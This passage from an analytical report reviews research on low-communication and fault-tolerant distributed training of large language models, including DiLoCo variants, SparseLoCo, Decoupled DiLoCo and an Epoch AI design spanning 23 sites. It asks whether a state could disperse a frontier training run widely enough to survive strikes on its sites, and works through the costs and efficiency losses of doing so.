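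### Compressing the updates

Sites can also send less data at each exchange. One way is quantisation, which rounds each number to fewer bits. Another is sparsification, which sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest, and treats the rest as zero. The Streaming DiLoCo paper found that rounding to 4 bits caused no visible loss in model quality, but setting values to zero made the model clearly worse.

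Error feedback repairs much of that damage. Each site keeps a record e of the changes it has not yet sent. At every exchange it does the following:

e ← βe + Δₘ

send the compressed version of e

e ← e − what it sent.

Here Δₘ is the site's own outer gradient. Suppose one weight needs to move by 0.2 in every round, but only changes of 1 or more are sent. Without error feedback, the site would never send this change. Error feedback adds up the unsent amounts, and if the running total fades by 5% per round, it passes 1 in the sixth round.

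Sarfi and colleagues built SparseLoCo on this idea. They noticed that the record of unsent changes does much the same job as DiLoCo's momentum, so they used it as a replacement. Their comparison involved a model with 512 million parameters, eight copies and an exchange every 15 steps:

| Method | Final loss | Size of each update | Number of exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 |
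| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3% of values at 2 bits | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 |
| SparseLoCo, sending under 1% of values at 2 bits | 2.79 | 5 MB | 163 |

With SparseLoCo set to send 3% of the values, each copy sent about 2.8 gigabytes over the whole run, roughly 900 times less than in ordinary training, and the model was almost as good. Compressing each transfer as much as SparseLoCo does would cut the 16-second transfer in the earlier example to about a quarter of a second. The method also worked in the public run described in *Covenant-72B* (2026), which trained a much larger model with 72 billion parameters.

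The saving shrinks as the number of sites grows. Complete updates can be added together along the way, so each site receives about the same amount of data however many take part. Sparse updates are harder to combine because each site picks different values to send. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that each site must therefore collect the others' updates separately, so the traffic grows in proportion to the number of sites. In the comparison above, a site with about 30 partners would receive as much data as one complete 8-bit update. This growth would be an obstacle for thousands of small contributors, but not for a dozen large campuses.

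### Does DiLoCo beat ordinary training?

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, by Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), is the most systematic study. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, tuning the settings separately each time. Every model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, regardless of how many copies of it shared the work, and the copies exchanged results every 30 steps. They then used the patterns they found to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters.

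The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary data parallelism. A minus sign means that DiLoCo did better.

| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

In this study, DiLoCo with one or two copies beats ordinary training once the model is large enough. Epoch AI also finds a 1.5-fold loss between one copy and eight in the same study. The two findings are consistent because the first compares DiLoCo with ordinary training, while the second compares DiLoCo runs with different numbers of copies.

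Charles and colleagues compare DiLoCo with ordinary training that has no outer optimiser. DiLoCo does better than ordinary training even with a single copy of the model, which has no other site to communicate with and so saves no communication. The improvement comes from the outer optimiser and its momentum. With two copies, this benefit is still large enough to offset the loss in performance from dividing the work, but with four or eight it isn't.

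Epoch AI compares DiLoCo with eight copies to DiLoCo with one. Both use the outer optimiser, so the comparison isolates the penalty from the extra copies. This is the more useful comparison for deterrence because a rival training at a single site can also use an outer optimiser, so the optimiser gives no advantage to a government that disperses its training.

The differences in the table look trivial, but a small gain in loss takes a lot of computation. Charles and colleagues summarise their results with the formula

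loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116),

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of copies. Larger models also got proportionally more text, so the computation grows with N squared. It follows that a 1% reduction in loss requires over 20% more computation. To cancel the effect of using M copies, a developer would need about M^0.24 times as much. For eight copies this is a factor of about 1.6, close to Epoch AI's 1.5.

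The extra computation depends strongly on model size, which a single factor doesn't show. Applying the same conversion to the individual results, eight copies need 1.5 times as much computation as one copy at 550 million parameters, but only 1.3 times as much at 2.4 billion. The tendency is similar at 10 billion parameters, where four copies need only about 10% more computation than one copy, or 6% more than ordinary training. Charles and colleagues also trained some of the smaller models on up to 16 times the usual amount of text, as developers now often do, and the pattern stayed much the same.

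### The extrapolation to 10,000 copies

Epoch AI estimates, "naively" by its own account, that 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as a centralised run. The figure follows if the computation needed rises by a factor of 1.5 every time the number of copies grows eightfold. The largest number of copies in the data was eight, so the estimate extrapolates to 1,250 times that many.

Nothing in the study supports a curve of that shape that far out. Charles and colleagues' own formula, extended in the same way, gives a factor of nearly nine. They also tested four kinds of formula on held-out results. The simple power law was the least accurate, and the most accurate was one in which the penalty grows much faster when there are many copies. They left open which form is right.

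Experiments with more copies now test the first part of the curve. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested up to 128 copies with a fixed amount of computation. For a model with 512 million parameters, standard DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.630 with one copy to 2.675 with eight and 2.863 with 64. By the conversion used above, training with eight copies was less efficient by a factor of about 1.4, close to what Epoch AI would expect. With 64 copies the factor was more than 5, while the rule of 1.5 per eightfold increase gives 2.25. The conversion is rough because the two teams trained on different text, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

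The sixfold figure for 10,000 copies is probably far too optimistic for small models trained with standard DiLoCo. It might be too pessimistic for very large models, because the penalty falls with size, so it should not be relied on heavily. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) combines published results in a simulation in which efficiency falls as the number of small sites grows, though large runs remain possible at higher cost.

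### Better ways to combine many copies

Horoi and colleagues tried to improve DiLoCo with a technique from model merging, in which researchers combine several separately trained models into one. When DiLoCo averages the changes from each copy of the model, a few strong directions tend to dominate the result. Their method, IsoLoCo, evens out the strength of the directions before passing the result to the outer optimiser. With 128 copies of a 178-million-parameter model, standard DiLoCo's final loss was 16.5% higher than that of ordinary training, and IsoLoCo's was 9.7% higher.

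The inner optimiser makes an even bigger difference. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) tested several with up to 96 copies in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*. At 512 million parameters and 96 copies, loss was higher than in ordinary training with the same optimiser by 12% for AdamW, 7.7% for Muon, 4.4% for SOAP and 2.1% for SPlus. The last three are newer optimisers that treat a whole matrix of weights together instead of scaling each weight separately.

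A low percentage here can mislead, because SPlus started from a worse position than SOAP. To help with choosing between one site and many, the next table compares the best method for each on the 512-million-parameter model, using the lowest loss from any of the four optimisers. The last column gives a rough conversion into computation, using Charles and colleagues' formula.

| Copies | Lowest loss | Increase over one site | Computation needed to make up for it |
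|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.563 | none | 1.0 times |
| 8 | 2.579 | 0.6% | 1.1 times |
| 16 | 2.598 | 1.4% | 1.3 times |
| 32 | 2.618 | 2.1% | 1.5 times |
| 64 | 2.646 | 3.2% | 1.9 times |
| 96 | 2.663 | 3.9% | 2.2 times |

With AdamW alone, the same conversion gives a penalty of more than ninefold for 96 copies. Most of the penalty that dispersal seemed to make unavoidable at that scale therefore came from the optimiser. A strategist who assumed that the penalty in the 2023 or 2025 papers was fixed would have been wrong within about a year.

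These experiments have many copies but small models. The largest model trained with many copies is in the February 2026 version of a paper by Thérien and colleagues. They trained models with 15 billion parameters in one copy and in 16, choosing the settings from results on models of up to 3.1 billion. With Muon as the inner optimiser, 16 copies nearly matched one. They also equalled ordinary AdamW training on standard language tests, although that is a lower bar because Muon generally does better than AdamW. The team lacked the resources to tune each method separately at this size, so small differences between runs are weak evidence that one method is better. Still, this is the closest experiment in the literature to the case that matters for deterrence, and the penalty for using 16 copies was small.

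### Why the number of copies matters more than the interval

If the penalty came mainly from the copies drifting apart between exchanges, frequent exchanges would largely eliminate it.

Belilovsky and colleagues tested this by letting the copies exchange after every step, which leaves no time for drift. They also removed the outer optimiser's momentum, so the test is not perfectly comparable with the others. With 64 copies and AdamW, loss was still almost 10% above that of ordinary training, compared with 11% when the copies exchanged every 30 steps.

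The order of operations is part of the cause. In ordinary training, the chips average their gradients first, and the optimiser then turns the average into a step. In DiLoCo, each copy's optimiser turns its own gradient into a step, and the averaging comes afterwards. The order makes no difference for the simplest optimisers. AdamW, however, divides by an estimate of how large the gradients have been, and each copy computes this estimate from its own small share of the data. With more copies, each share is smaller and noisier. SOAP and SPlus do better because they spread the noise more evenly over all directions, so averaging removes more of the harm.

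In Horoi and colleagues' experiments with a 178-million-parameter model, adding copies raised DiLoCo's loss more than lengthening the interval between synchronizations did. With eight copies, lengthening the interval from 30 steps to 240 raised the loss by 2%, while using eight times as many copies at the 30-step interval raised it by 8%.

Infrequent communication makes it easier to train across a modest number of large sites connected by ordinary links, because it reduces the bandwidth needed between them. Charles and colleagues calculated the bandwidth that a model the size of DeepSeek v3 would need to keep its chips busy 95% of the time. Ordinary training needs 687 gigabits per second between sites. DiLoCo needs 72 if the sites exchange updates every 100 steps, and 28 if they do so every 300. They also found that longer intervals between exchanges do less harm to larger models.

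Training a separate copy of the model at each of hundreds of sites carries a penalty that better cables would not remove. This is a problem for a project that hopes to escape attack by spreading out that widely. The developer could avoid some of the penalty by connecting groups of neighbouring sites well enough for each group to train a single copy, but a strike on one site might then stop its whole group.

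### Ten or twenty sites

A state dispersing a frontier run across large facilities would need perhaps 10 or 20 copies, well within the range researchers have tested. For a 512-million-parameter model, the best results correspond to an efficiency of about 88% with eight copies and about 76% with 16. The efficiency loss shrinks as models grow, so the 90% used in the ten-site example looks reasonable for a frontier model and may even be too low, provided the developer uses a good optimiser and has tuned it for this purpose.

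Batch size is another reason to expect large runs to do better. In Belilovsky and colleagues' experiments, 96 copies of the larger model shared a batch of 2 million tokens, so each copy processed about 21,000 tokens per step, or about ten passages of text. Twenty sites sharing one of DeepSeek v3's largest batches would have over 3 million tokens each, and their gradients would presumably be far less noisy. Charles and colleagues also found that the best batch size roughly doubles between one copy and eight. Training with larger batches takes fewer sequential steps, so a developer with enough chips could recover some of the lost time.

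The main uncertainty is whether these results hold for much larger models. DeepSeek v3 has about 45 times as many parameters as the largest model in these controlled comparisons. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network handles each token, while most of the experiments used simpler designs. Studies have repeatedly found a favourable trend with size, but a frontier developer would be relying on it well outside the tested range, and a wrong choice of settings could waste weeks on a cluster worth billions of dollars.

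Communicating infrequently is also not enough for a training run to survive an attack. In standard and streaming DiLoCo, as in ordinary data parallelism, the loss of one site can halt the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which the remaining sites keep training.

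## Experiments on losing hardware during a run

Large training runs constantly lose machines to ordinary breakdowns, so developers have tested ways to keep runs going when machines fail. Some of these experiments are also relevant to what would happen if a strike destroyed part of a run's hardware.

### Why one failed machine can stop a run

If one machine dies during ordinary data parallelism, the others wait for gradients that never arrive. In *FailBench*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) killed one worker in each of eight small training set-ups, each running on eight GPUs. Training halted in six of them, where the surviving workers waited about ten minutes until a software timeout ended the job.

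Restarting a large cluster after a failure is slow. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe the problem at Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. With 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes and a restart takes up to 10 minutes, so the cluster trains only 44% of the time. Reconnecting the GPUs alone takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs.

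Meta restarts only the copy of the model that contains the failed machine, while the other copies continue. On 98,000 GPUs this cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. Meta also keeps each copy within one building and places different copies in different buildings, so losing a building should leave some copies intact. But the copies still exchange gradients at every step, over a fast network that joins neighbouring buildings, so the method suits a large campus better than sites hundreds of kilometres apart.

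Two set-ups kept running in Aljbab and Barrak's test. In one, a central server used whatever gradients arrived within five seconds. This set-up ran 14% slower after losing one of its seven workers, almost exactly matching the share of computing power it had lost.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, applies a similar idea to low-communication training. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains a full copy of the model on its own data without waiting for the others. A central program, the synchroniser, holds the shared version of the weights and performs DiLoCo's outer update.

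*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a method that keeps Streaming DiLoCo's fragments. It uses 24 of them, and one is due for exchange at each step. The synchroniser collects that fragment from the learners, merges their changes and sends back the result, which replaces each learner's own version. The exchange takes up to two steps.

The synchroniser needs to hear from only a minimum number of learners, the quorum, before it merges a fragment. Google usually set the quorum to one, so training can continue even if seven of eight learners are missing. But a quorum of one would also let the synchroniser merge the first learner's work and ignore the rest, so it waits a little longer for others to report. This grace window has to fit into spare time:

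spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach quorum + time to merge and send).

If a step takes 5 seconds, reaching quorum takes 1 second and the exchange takes 4 seconds, there are 5 seconds to spare. The synchroniser can wait for most of that time without causing a delay.

Learners that report may have done different amounts of work, so the synchroniser gives each one a weight:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken).

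Suppose a healthy learner takes 24 steps of 1 million tokens each. A slow learner that takes only 12 such steps gets half the healthy learner's weight. A learner that has lost half its chips and takes 24 steps of half a million tokens each gets a quarter of the healthy learner's weight.

Losing learners could also change the size of the merged update. Changes from different learners point in nearly unrelated directions, so they partly cancel in a plain average, and they cancel more when there are more learners. Losing three of eight learners would make a plain average about a quarter larger. For most of the model, Google therefore averages the length and direction of the changes separately, which keeps the size of the update roughly constant.

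A learner that returns after a short interruption resumes with slightly outdated weights, and the normal exchange brings it up to date. After a long absence, it copies the weights and optimiser state from a healthy learner, stores the updates that arrive during the transfer, and applies them before rejoining. New learners join the same way.

### Goodput under simulated failures

Google measured goodput, the share of allotted machine time spent on useful training steps. It assumed each chip fails about once a year, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds on average. In the simulation, a failed chip takes its whole slice (a block of connected chips) out of the run, and the slice returns after a random delay.

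| Set-up | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Elastic data parallelism can drop a failed slice and continue with the rest, but every machine has to pause while the software reorganises the run. In Decoupled DiLoCo, only the affected learner pauses. In a simulation with eight learners and 1.2 million chips, at least one learner was always training.

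It is fairer to compare the 88% with 58% than with the 27% in Google's publicity, because elastic methods already exist. As a rule of thumb from the same simulations, a run with M learners has about the same goodput as a single-learner run with 1/M as many chips. In the table, for example, eight learners on 1.2 million chips and one elastic learner on 150,000 both reach 88%.

### Effects on the finished model

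To see whether failures harm learning, Google trained models on thousands of chips while simulating failures on a schedule. Whenever a simulated failure removed a slice of chips, the team shrank the batch of data accordingly.

The main test trained a model with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. With failures at the rate for 1.2 million chips, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on vision benchmarks. Elastic data parallelism scored 69.7 and 59.4 under the same conditions, and 70.1 and 58.7 with no failures. A mixture-of-experts model also scored about the same with and without failures.

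Google then compared the two methods at three sizes, without failures and with less training data:

| Parameters | Text, data parallelism | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision, data parallelism | Vision, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Google describes these results as a match, which is fair for text, but the vision scores are 0.6 to 2.1 points lower at all three model sizes. More training may close the gap. When the team trained the 2-billion-parameter model on 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 26 billion, Decoupled DiLoCo scored higher on both text and vision.

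Adding learners improves resilience but may reduce quality somewhat. At 2 billion parameters, going from 8 to 16 learners left the average text score unchanged but lowered the average vision score from 37.6 to 33.6. The team expects this drop to be smaller with larger models and more data.

### Mixed chips and temporary capacity

An owner that lost a site might have to replace it with whatever chips were available. Google tested a training run on two generations of its TPUs, with four learners on each. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation.

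When the synchroniser waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84%. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100%, but the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the synchroniser often merged the work of only one learner at a time. Adding the grace window kept goodput at 100% and raised the vision score to 37.0. The text average was slightly higher than in the run that waited for all eight learners.

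Another experiment started with four learners and added between one and 12 more at intervals, to imitate spare capacity that becomes available at night. The total computation stayed the same, and half of it took place while the extra learners were present. Doubling the number of learners cut training time to 75% of the original, and quadrupling it cut the time to 62%. Both figures match the times calculated by assuming that learners join and leave without delaying training. Elastic data parallelism was slower than the original run until the number of learners had more than doubled.

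In this experiment, the run also lost three-quarters of its computing power at once whenever the 12 extra learners left. Its final benchmark scores were still almost the same as those of a run with four learners throughout. The departures were planned, though, and the four original learners always stayed.

### A run across four regions

The best-known bandwidth figures for Decoupled DiLoCo come from a simulation. For a model with 5 billion parameters, one-second steps and eight data centres, ordinary data parallelism needs 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84. Part of the reduction comes from compressing each number to 4 bits, without which Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 gigabits per second.

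*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, reports that the company also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The eight learners ran at about the same speed as they did in a single data centre.

Douillard adds that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training. The technical paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning to use the conventional method would have reserved more bandwidth. The run is good evidence that the method works over long distances with modest bandwidth. However, Google does not report disconnecting a region during the run, so it doesn't show how the method would handle a strike.

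### How a strike differs from a breakdown

The simulated failures were random, affected one slice at a time and were usually temporary, whereas a strike would permanently remove whole sites at once.

A strike is in one respect easier to survive than the failures in the experiment, because it happens once or a few times rather than every 26 seconds. If the links between sites were fast enough for elastic data parallelism, training would pause for perhaps a minute and then continue on the surviving machines. Even a run that had to restart from a checkpoint might lose only hours. The gap between 88% and 58% comes from pauses repeated thousands of times, so it does not measure how much better Decoupled DiLoCo would withstand an attack.

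Decoupled DiLoCo could still save an owner the time needed to reorganise a run. If three of eight equal learners disappeared, the other five would continue at 62.5% of the original speed. In the ten-site example, continuing this way would save nearly all of the two weeks allowed for restarting. The rest of the delay comes from the lost computing power, which no software can recover.

Backups designed for random failures may also fail in a strike. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a training system in which machines hold copies of each other's data. The paper estimates that, if machines fail independently, the chance of losing any data because a machine and its backup fail in the same step is about one in 80,000 over a run of 100,000 steps. The estimate does not hold if the two machines share a network switch or power unit that fails. A missile hitting a building is a more extreme case of the same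 problem, so the copies need to be at different sites.

Training can stop even when a copy of the data survives. Aljbab and Barrak crashed two machines at once in a set-up that kept two backups of its data. Training stopped because the remaining machines could not form a new working group without the crashed ones.

Replacing a destroyed site would require a lot of network bandwidth. Google's software gives a new learner 24 steps to copy data equal to about three times the model's weights. For a model the size of DeepSeek v3, stored at 16 bits per number, that is about 32 trillion bits. At 20 seconds per step, roughly the pace Meta reports for its largest runs, the transfer would need 67 gigabits per second. Over a 5-gigabit-per-second link it would take almost two hours, so the owner would have to relax the 24-step limit or briefly hold up the other learners.

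### The synchroniser as a shared dependency

Every learner depends on the synchroniser to stay in agreement with the others. Google runs it on ordinary processors, which the company considers much more stable than AI chips, and divides it into one shard per learner. If a learner fails, its shard is supposed to remain and count that learner's contribution as zero.

That assumption is reasonable for a broken chip but much less so for a fire that destroys a building. Google's bandwidth estimates treat the data centres as a ring that exchanges fragments, so each shard would presumably sit at the same site as its learner, and a strike would destroy both. The shards merge their data through a collective exchange like the one that halts ordinary runs. Unless the software could quickly drop or replace a missing shard, merging might stop everywhere. Google reports no test of this. Sharding mainly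 spreads out the work and network traffic and does not provide spare synchronisers.

If merging did stop, the learners would keep training, but their copies would drift apart, which could harm the model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports that, with eight copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 18.65 when the copies synchronised every 100 steps and 28.17 when they synchronised every 1,000. In the first DiLoCo experiments, intervals that long did far less harm. A single long gap should also do less harm than long intervals throughout a run. At 20 seconds per step, 1,000 steps take more than five hours, which might be enough time to start a new synchroniser.

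Checkpoints would help a run recover from lost hardware. The synchroniser saves the shared weights and the outer optimiser's state at regular intervals, then sends a marker that prompts each learner to save its own state. It also records messages still in transit, so that the saved files are consistent with each other, and leaves out learners that have failed. Google treats restarting from these files as a fallback for extreme failures, and it works only if a copy survives somewhere other than on the lost hardware.

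A strike on the synchroniser alone probably wouldn't destroy the model, even without a recent checkpoint, because every learner holds a full set of weights. Engineers could start a new synchroniser from one learner's weights and would lose mainly the outer optimiser's momentum. The synchroniser needs no scarce chips, so an owner could keep several replacements ready in places an attacker would struggle to identify. The learners and the synchroniser also all depend on Pathways, Google's wider control software, to allocate their hardware.

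Gossip methods have no central synchroniser. Each machine averages its weights with a few others, and the information gradually spreads through the network. This was the only design in Aljbab and Barrak's tests that reliably continued after two or three machines crashed. However, the copies never fully agree. In the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment, a version that used only pairwise exchanges reached a perplexity of 15.83 after 30 billion tokens, against 15.52 for standard DiLoCo. The method coped well with simulated failures in 5% of communications, but its developers say that full fault tolerance remains difficult, especially when delays affect many links together. An attack on power and fibre would delay many links at once.

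### A test closer to a strike

A company with several data centres could learn much more by switching some of them off. It would need a run spread over eight or more real sites, preferably training a model much larger than the 12-billion-parameter one Google used. Partway through, without warning the engineers running it, the company would cut the power and network connections at three sites within a few minutes and never restore them. Between them, the three sites should hold a shard of the synchroniser and the main store of checkpoints.

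The most useful measurements would be how long the other sites took to resume merging and whether the model then improved as fast as the remaining computing power allowed. A permanent loss makes every later batch smaller, so engineers might need to change the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. In Meta's tests on 256 GPUs, this adjustment smoothed out the disturbance when a copy of the model dropped out, but those copies later rejoined the run.

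The company could repeat the test with a second loss a few days later, or with replacement chips at a site that had never been part of the run. It should also run the test without help from staff at the three sites, since a real attack might kill them or cut them off.

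## An engineering estimate for one run across 23 sites

The models in these experiments were far smaller than any a state would train in a bid for dominance. In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out on paper how a company could train a much larger model across 23 sites in the eastern United States. It was studying whether a shortage of electricity in any one place would hold back AI, so it did not intend the design as a defence against attack.

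### Why electricity favours several sites

Epoch AI expects the largest training clusters to need about 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the biggest American power plant can produce. In 2024 the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some locations could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Utilities also fear that a single huge customer might go bankrupt or need less power than expected. The highest-capacity US transmission lines carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances. A company could generate its own power, but Epoch AI knew of no AI data centre that planned to produce more than a gigawatt off the grid.

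Smaller amounts of power are easier to find. Utilities build enough plants to meet peak demand, so many plants sit idle for most of the year. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 76 gigawatts of spare capacity, if data centres agree to cut back for about 22 hours a year. It searched government records for underused gas plants and chose 23 with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, from Illinois to New Jersey and Georgia. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only 2% of what it could in a year.

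Epoch AI doubts that these plants could spare that much power, and uses them only to show that the capacity exists. Splitting the load may also save less time than it seems to. All 23 sites exceed 200 megawatts, and requests for grid connections above that size take over 55 months to process.

### The model and the size of the run

Ten gigawatts would power about 51,000 racks, each holding 72 NVIDIA chips. A rack can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and Epoch AI assumes that training uses 30% of this. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is

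51,000 × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The imagined run takes roughly 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the computation used to train Grok 4, the largest known run when Epoch AI did the calculation. The model is a mixture-of-experts with 72 trillion parameters, but it uses only 4 trillion of them for each token. It trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, and training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, which gives the total.

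The sites use ordinary data parallelism and synchronise at every step, so the only loss from dispersal is the time chips spend waiting for the network.

### Fitting the exchange into each step

Larger batches mean fewer steps and therefore fewer exchanges. But beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, adding text to a batch does little to reduce the number of steps. Epoch AI puts this limit at about 1.1 billion tokens for a run of this length. At that batch size, the run needs about 1.8 million steps to process 2,000 trillion tokens. To finish in 100 days, it can spend about 4.8 seconds on each step.

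The fibre network forms a ring 4,800 kilometres long. At each step, the sites pass partial sums of their gradients around it in both directions until every site has the total. Each link carries about one number per parameter each way. At 16 bits per number, 72 trillion parameters come to 1.15 petabits, where a petabit is a million gigabits. Epoch AI gives each link 6 petabits per second, so the exchange takes

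1.15 / 6 ≈ 0.19 seconds for sending the data

4,800 km × 5 microseconds ≈ 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel.

The exchange takes just under 0.22 seconds in total, or 4.5% of a 4.8-second step. Even if no computation happened during the exchange, a 100-day run would take less than five extra days. Switching equipment adds about 28 microseconds at each site, which is negligible across 23 sites. The smallest site would have about 1,530 racks, and their network ports could together handle 44 petabits per second, enough for the site's two links.

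### What the network would cost

Burying the cable, mostly along highways, costs about $53,000 per kilometre, and the fibre adds another $6,700 per kilometre. The ring therefore costs roughly $290 million. Switches add $120 million, bringing the network's total to about $410 million. The buildings would cost roughly $90 billion and the racks $150 billion, so the network adds less than 0.2% to their combined cost.

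This is probably too low, because Epoch AI's budget doesn't include transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. At 800 gigabits per channel, each link needs about 7,500 transceivers at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring, so every $1,000 in the price of a transceiver adds $345 million. Transformer quotes the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. Those deals may cover much more than one ring, but even $10 billion would be about 4% of the cost of the buildings and racks. The price of fibre would not stop a government that wanted to disperse a run, although getting permission to lay it across a dozen states might take years.

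The design needs dedicated fibre. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic carries 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of the capacity Epoch AI assumes for each link. At that speed an exchange would take 5.8 seconds and the run about 220 days, unless the sites could keep computing during the exchange. An ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 32 hours for each step. Low-communication methods would need far less bandwidth, but they would bring back the learning losses that this design avoids.

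### How much depends on the batch size

The estimate of 1.1 billion tokens is the weakest number in the calculation. It relies on a trend from *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025). *Power Lines* trained about 400 models and found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. Its largest model had 3.3 billion parameters, and its longest run used 549 billion tokens. Epoch AI extends the trend to over 3,600 times as much text as that run used.

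Other evidence partly supports the extrapolation. Bergsma and colleagues compare their formula with another team's, which would give about 1.8 billion tokens here. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues tested batches of up to 100 million tokens on mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters. AdamW did worse at that batch size, but Muon and SOAP still learned efficiently. Epoch AI's batches would be 11 times as large. A mixture-of-experts model may tolerate such large batches better than most models, because each expert sees only a small part of the batch.

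Researchers also disagree about the optimal batch size, which gives the best model for a fixed amount of text and is usually smaller than the critical batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares four formulas for it. For a run on 2,000 trillion tokens, they give batch sizes from about 45 million to 2.9 billion tokens, and two are near 300 million. Formulas that roughly agree at the scale of the experiments can differ widely at this much larger scale.

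The next table shows what happens if the developer has to use smaller batches. The amount of text and the network are unchanged, and exchange and computation do not overlap.

| Tokens per batch | Seconds per step | Time added by exchanges | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 4.8 | 4.5% | 105 days |
| 300 million | 1.3 | 17% | 117 days |
| 100 million | 0.43 | 50% | 150 days |
| 63 million (DeepSeek v3's largest) | 0.27 | 79% | 179 days |

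So the 5% penalty holds only for very large batches, and these have a cost of their own. If D is the least text that could produce a model of a given quality, Bergsma and colleagues find that training with batches of size B requires

D × (1 + B / critical batch size).

At the critical size, the run therefore needs twice the minimum amount of text. On Epoch AI's assumptions, cutting the batch to 300 million tokens would reduce the text needed by over a third. A single campus could then finish in about 64 days, and the 23 sites in about 74, if the chips stayed as busy despite having less work per step. Both are faster than the original plan, but dispersal would add 17% to the training time instead of 4.5%. Doubling the bandwidth would reduce that to about 9%, for roughly $150 million more at Epoch AI's prices. The slowdown looks manageable even if the batch-size estimate is several times too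 high, but "under 5%" is close to the best case.

The assumption about chip use matters less. In Epoch AI's records of past runs, developers achieved between 17% and 55% of their chips' peak performance. At 55%, the computation would take 55 days, but each step would be so short that exchanges between sites would add about 8% to that time. Faster chips would have the same effect.

Other assumptions make the estimate more demanding on the network than a real run might be. Traffic depends on all 72 trillion parameters, while computation depends only on the 4 trillion used for each token, so a less sparse model would send far less data for the same amount of computation. Epoch AI also assumed pure pre-training as a stress test. It expects that a real project would use much of its computing power for reinforcement learning and generating training data, which are easier to distribute across sites.

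### Why companies still prefer large campuses

Epoch AI concludes that a dispersed run of this size is feasible, but expects companies to avoid it when they can get enough power in one place. A dispersed run needs more permits and makes it harder to schedule work and save checkpoints. A single campus avoids these problems but requires a harder negotiation with one utility.

Construction since then fits that expectation. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site in New Carlisle, built by Amazon for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts, and expects Microsoft's Wisconsin campus to reach 2,263 megawatts by 2028. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest training run in two years could use the equivalent of 2.5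 million H100s, while the Wisconsin campus and Meta's Hyperion would each hold about 5 million when complete. If so, one campus could hold the largest run, and a shortage of power would not force companies to split it.

For runs of 10 gigawatts or more, Epoch AI still expects companies to connect several sites, each with hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts. In a later article, it describes splitting such a run into ten blocks of about a gigawatt each. This is close to the ten-site example, and companies could choose it for purely commercial reasons.

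### The design as a defence

The 23-site network would be a poor way to hide a training run. Even the smallest site would have over 200 megawatts of computing equipment, and Epoch AI's public tracker tries to include American sites above about 100 megawatts. A rival could also list the likely locations itself, since Epoch AI found the plants in published records. A plant that used to run for a few days a year and now ran constantly would stand out in the next edition of those records.

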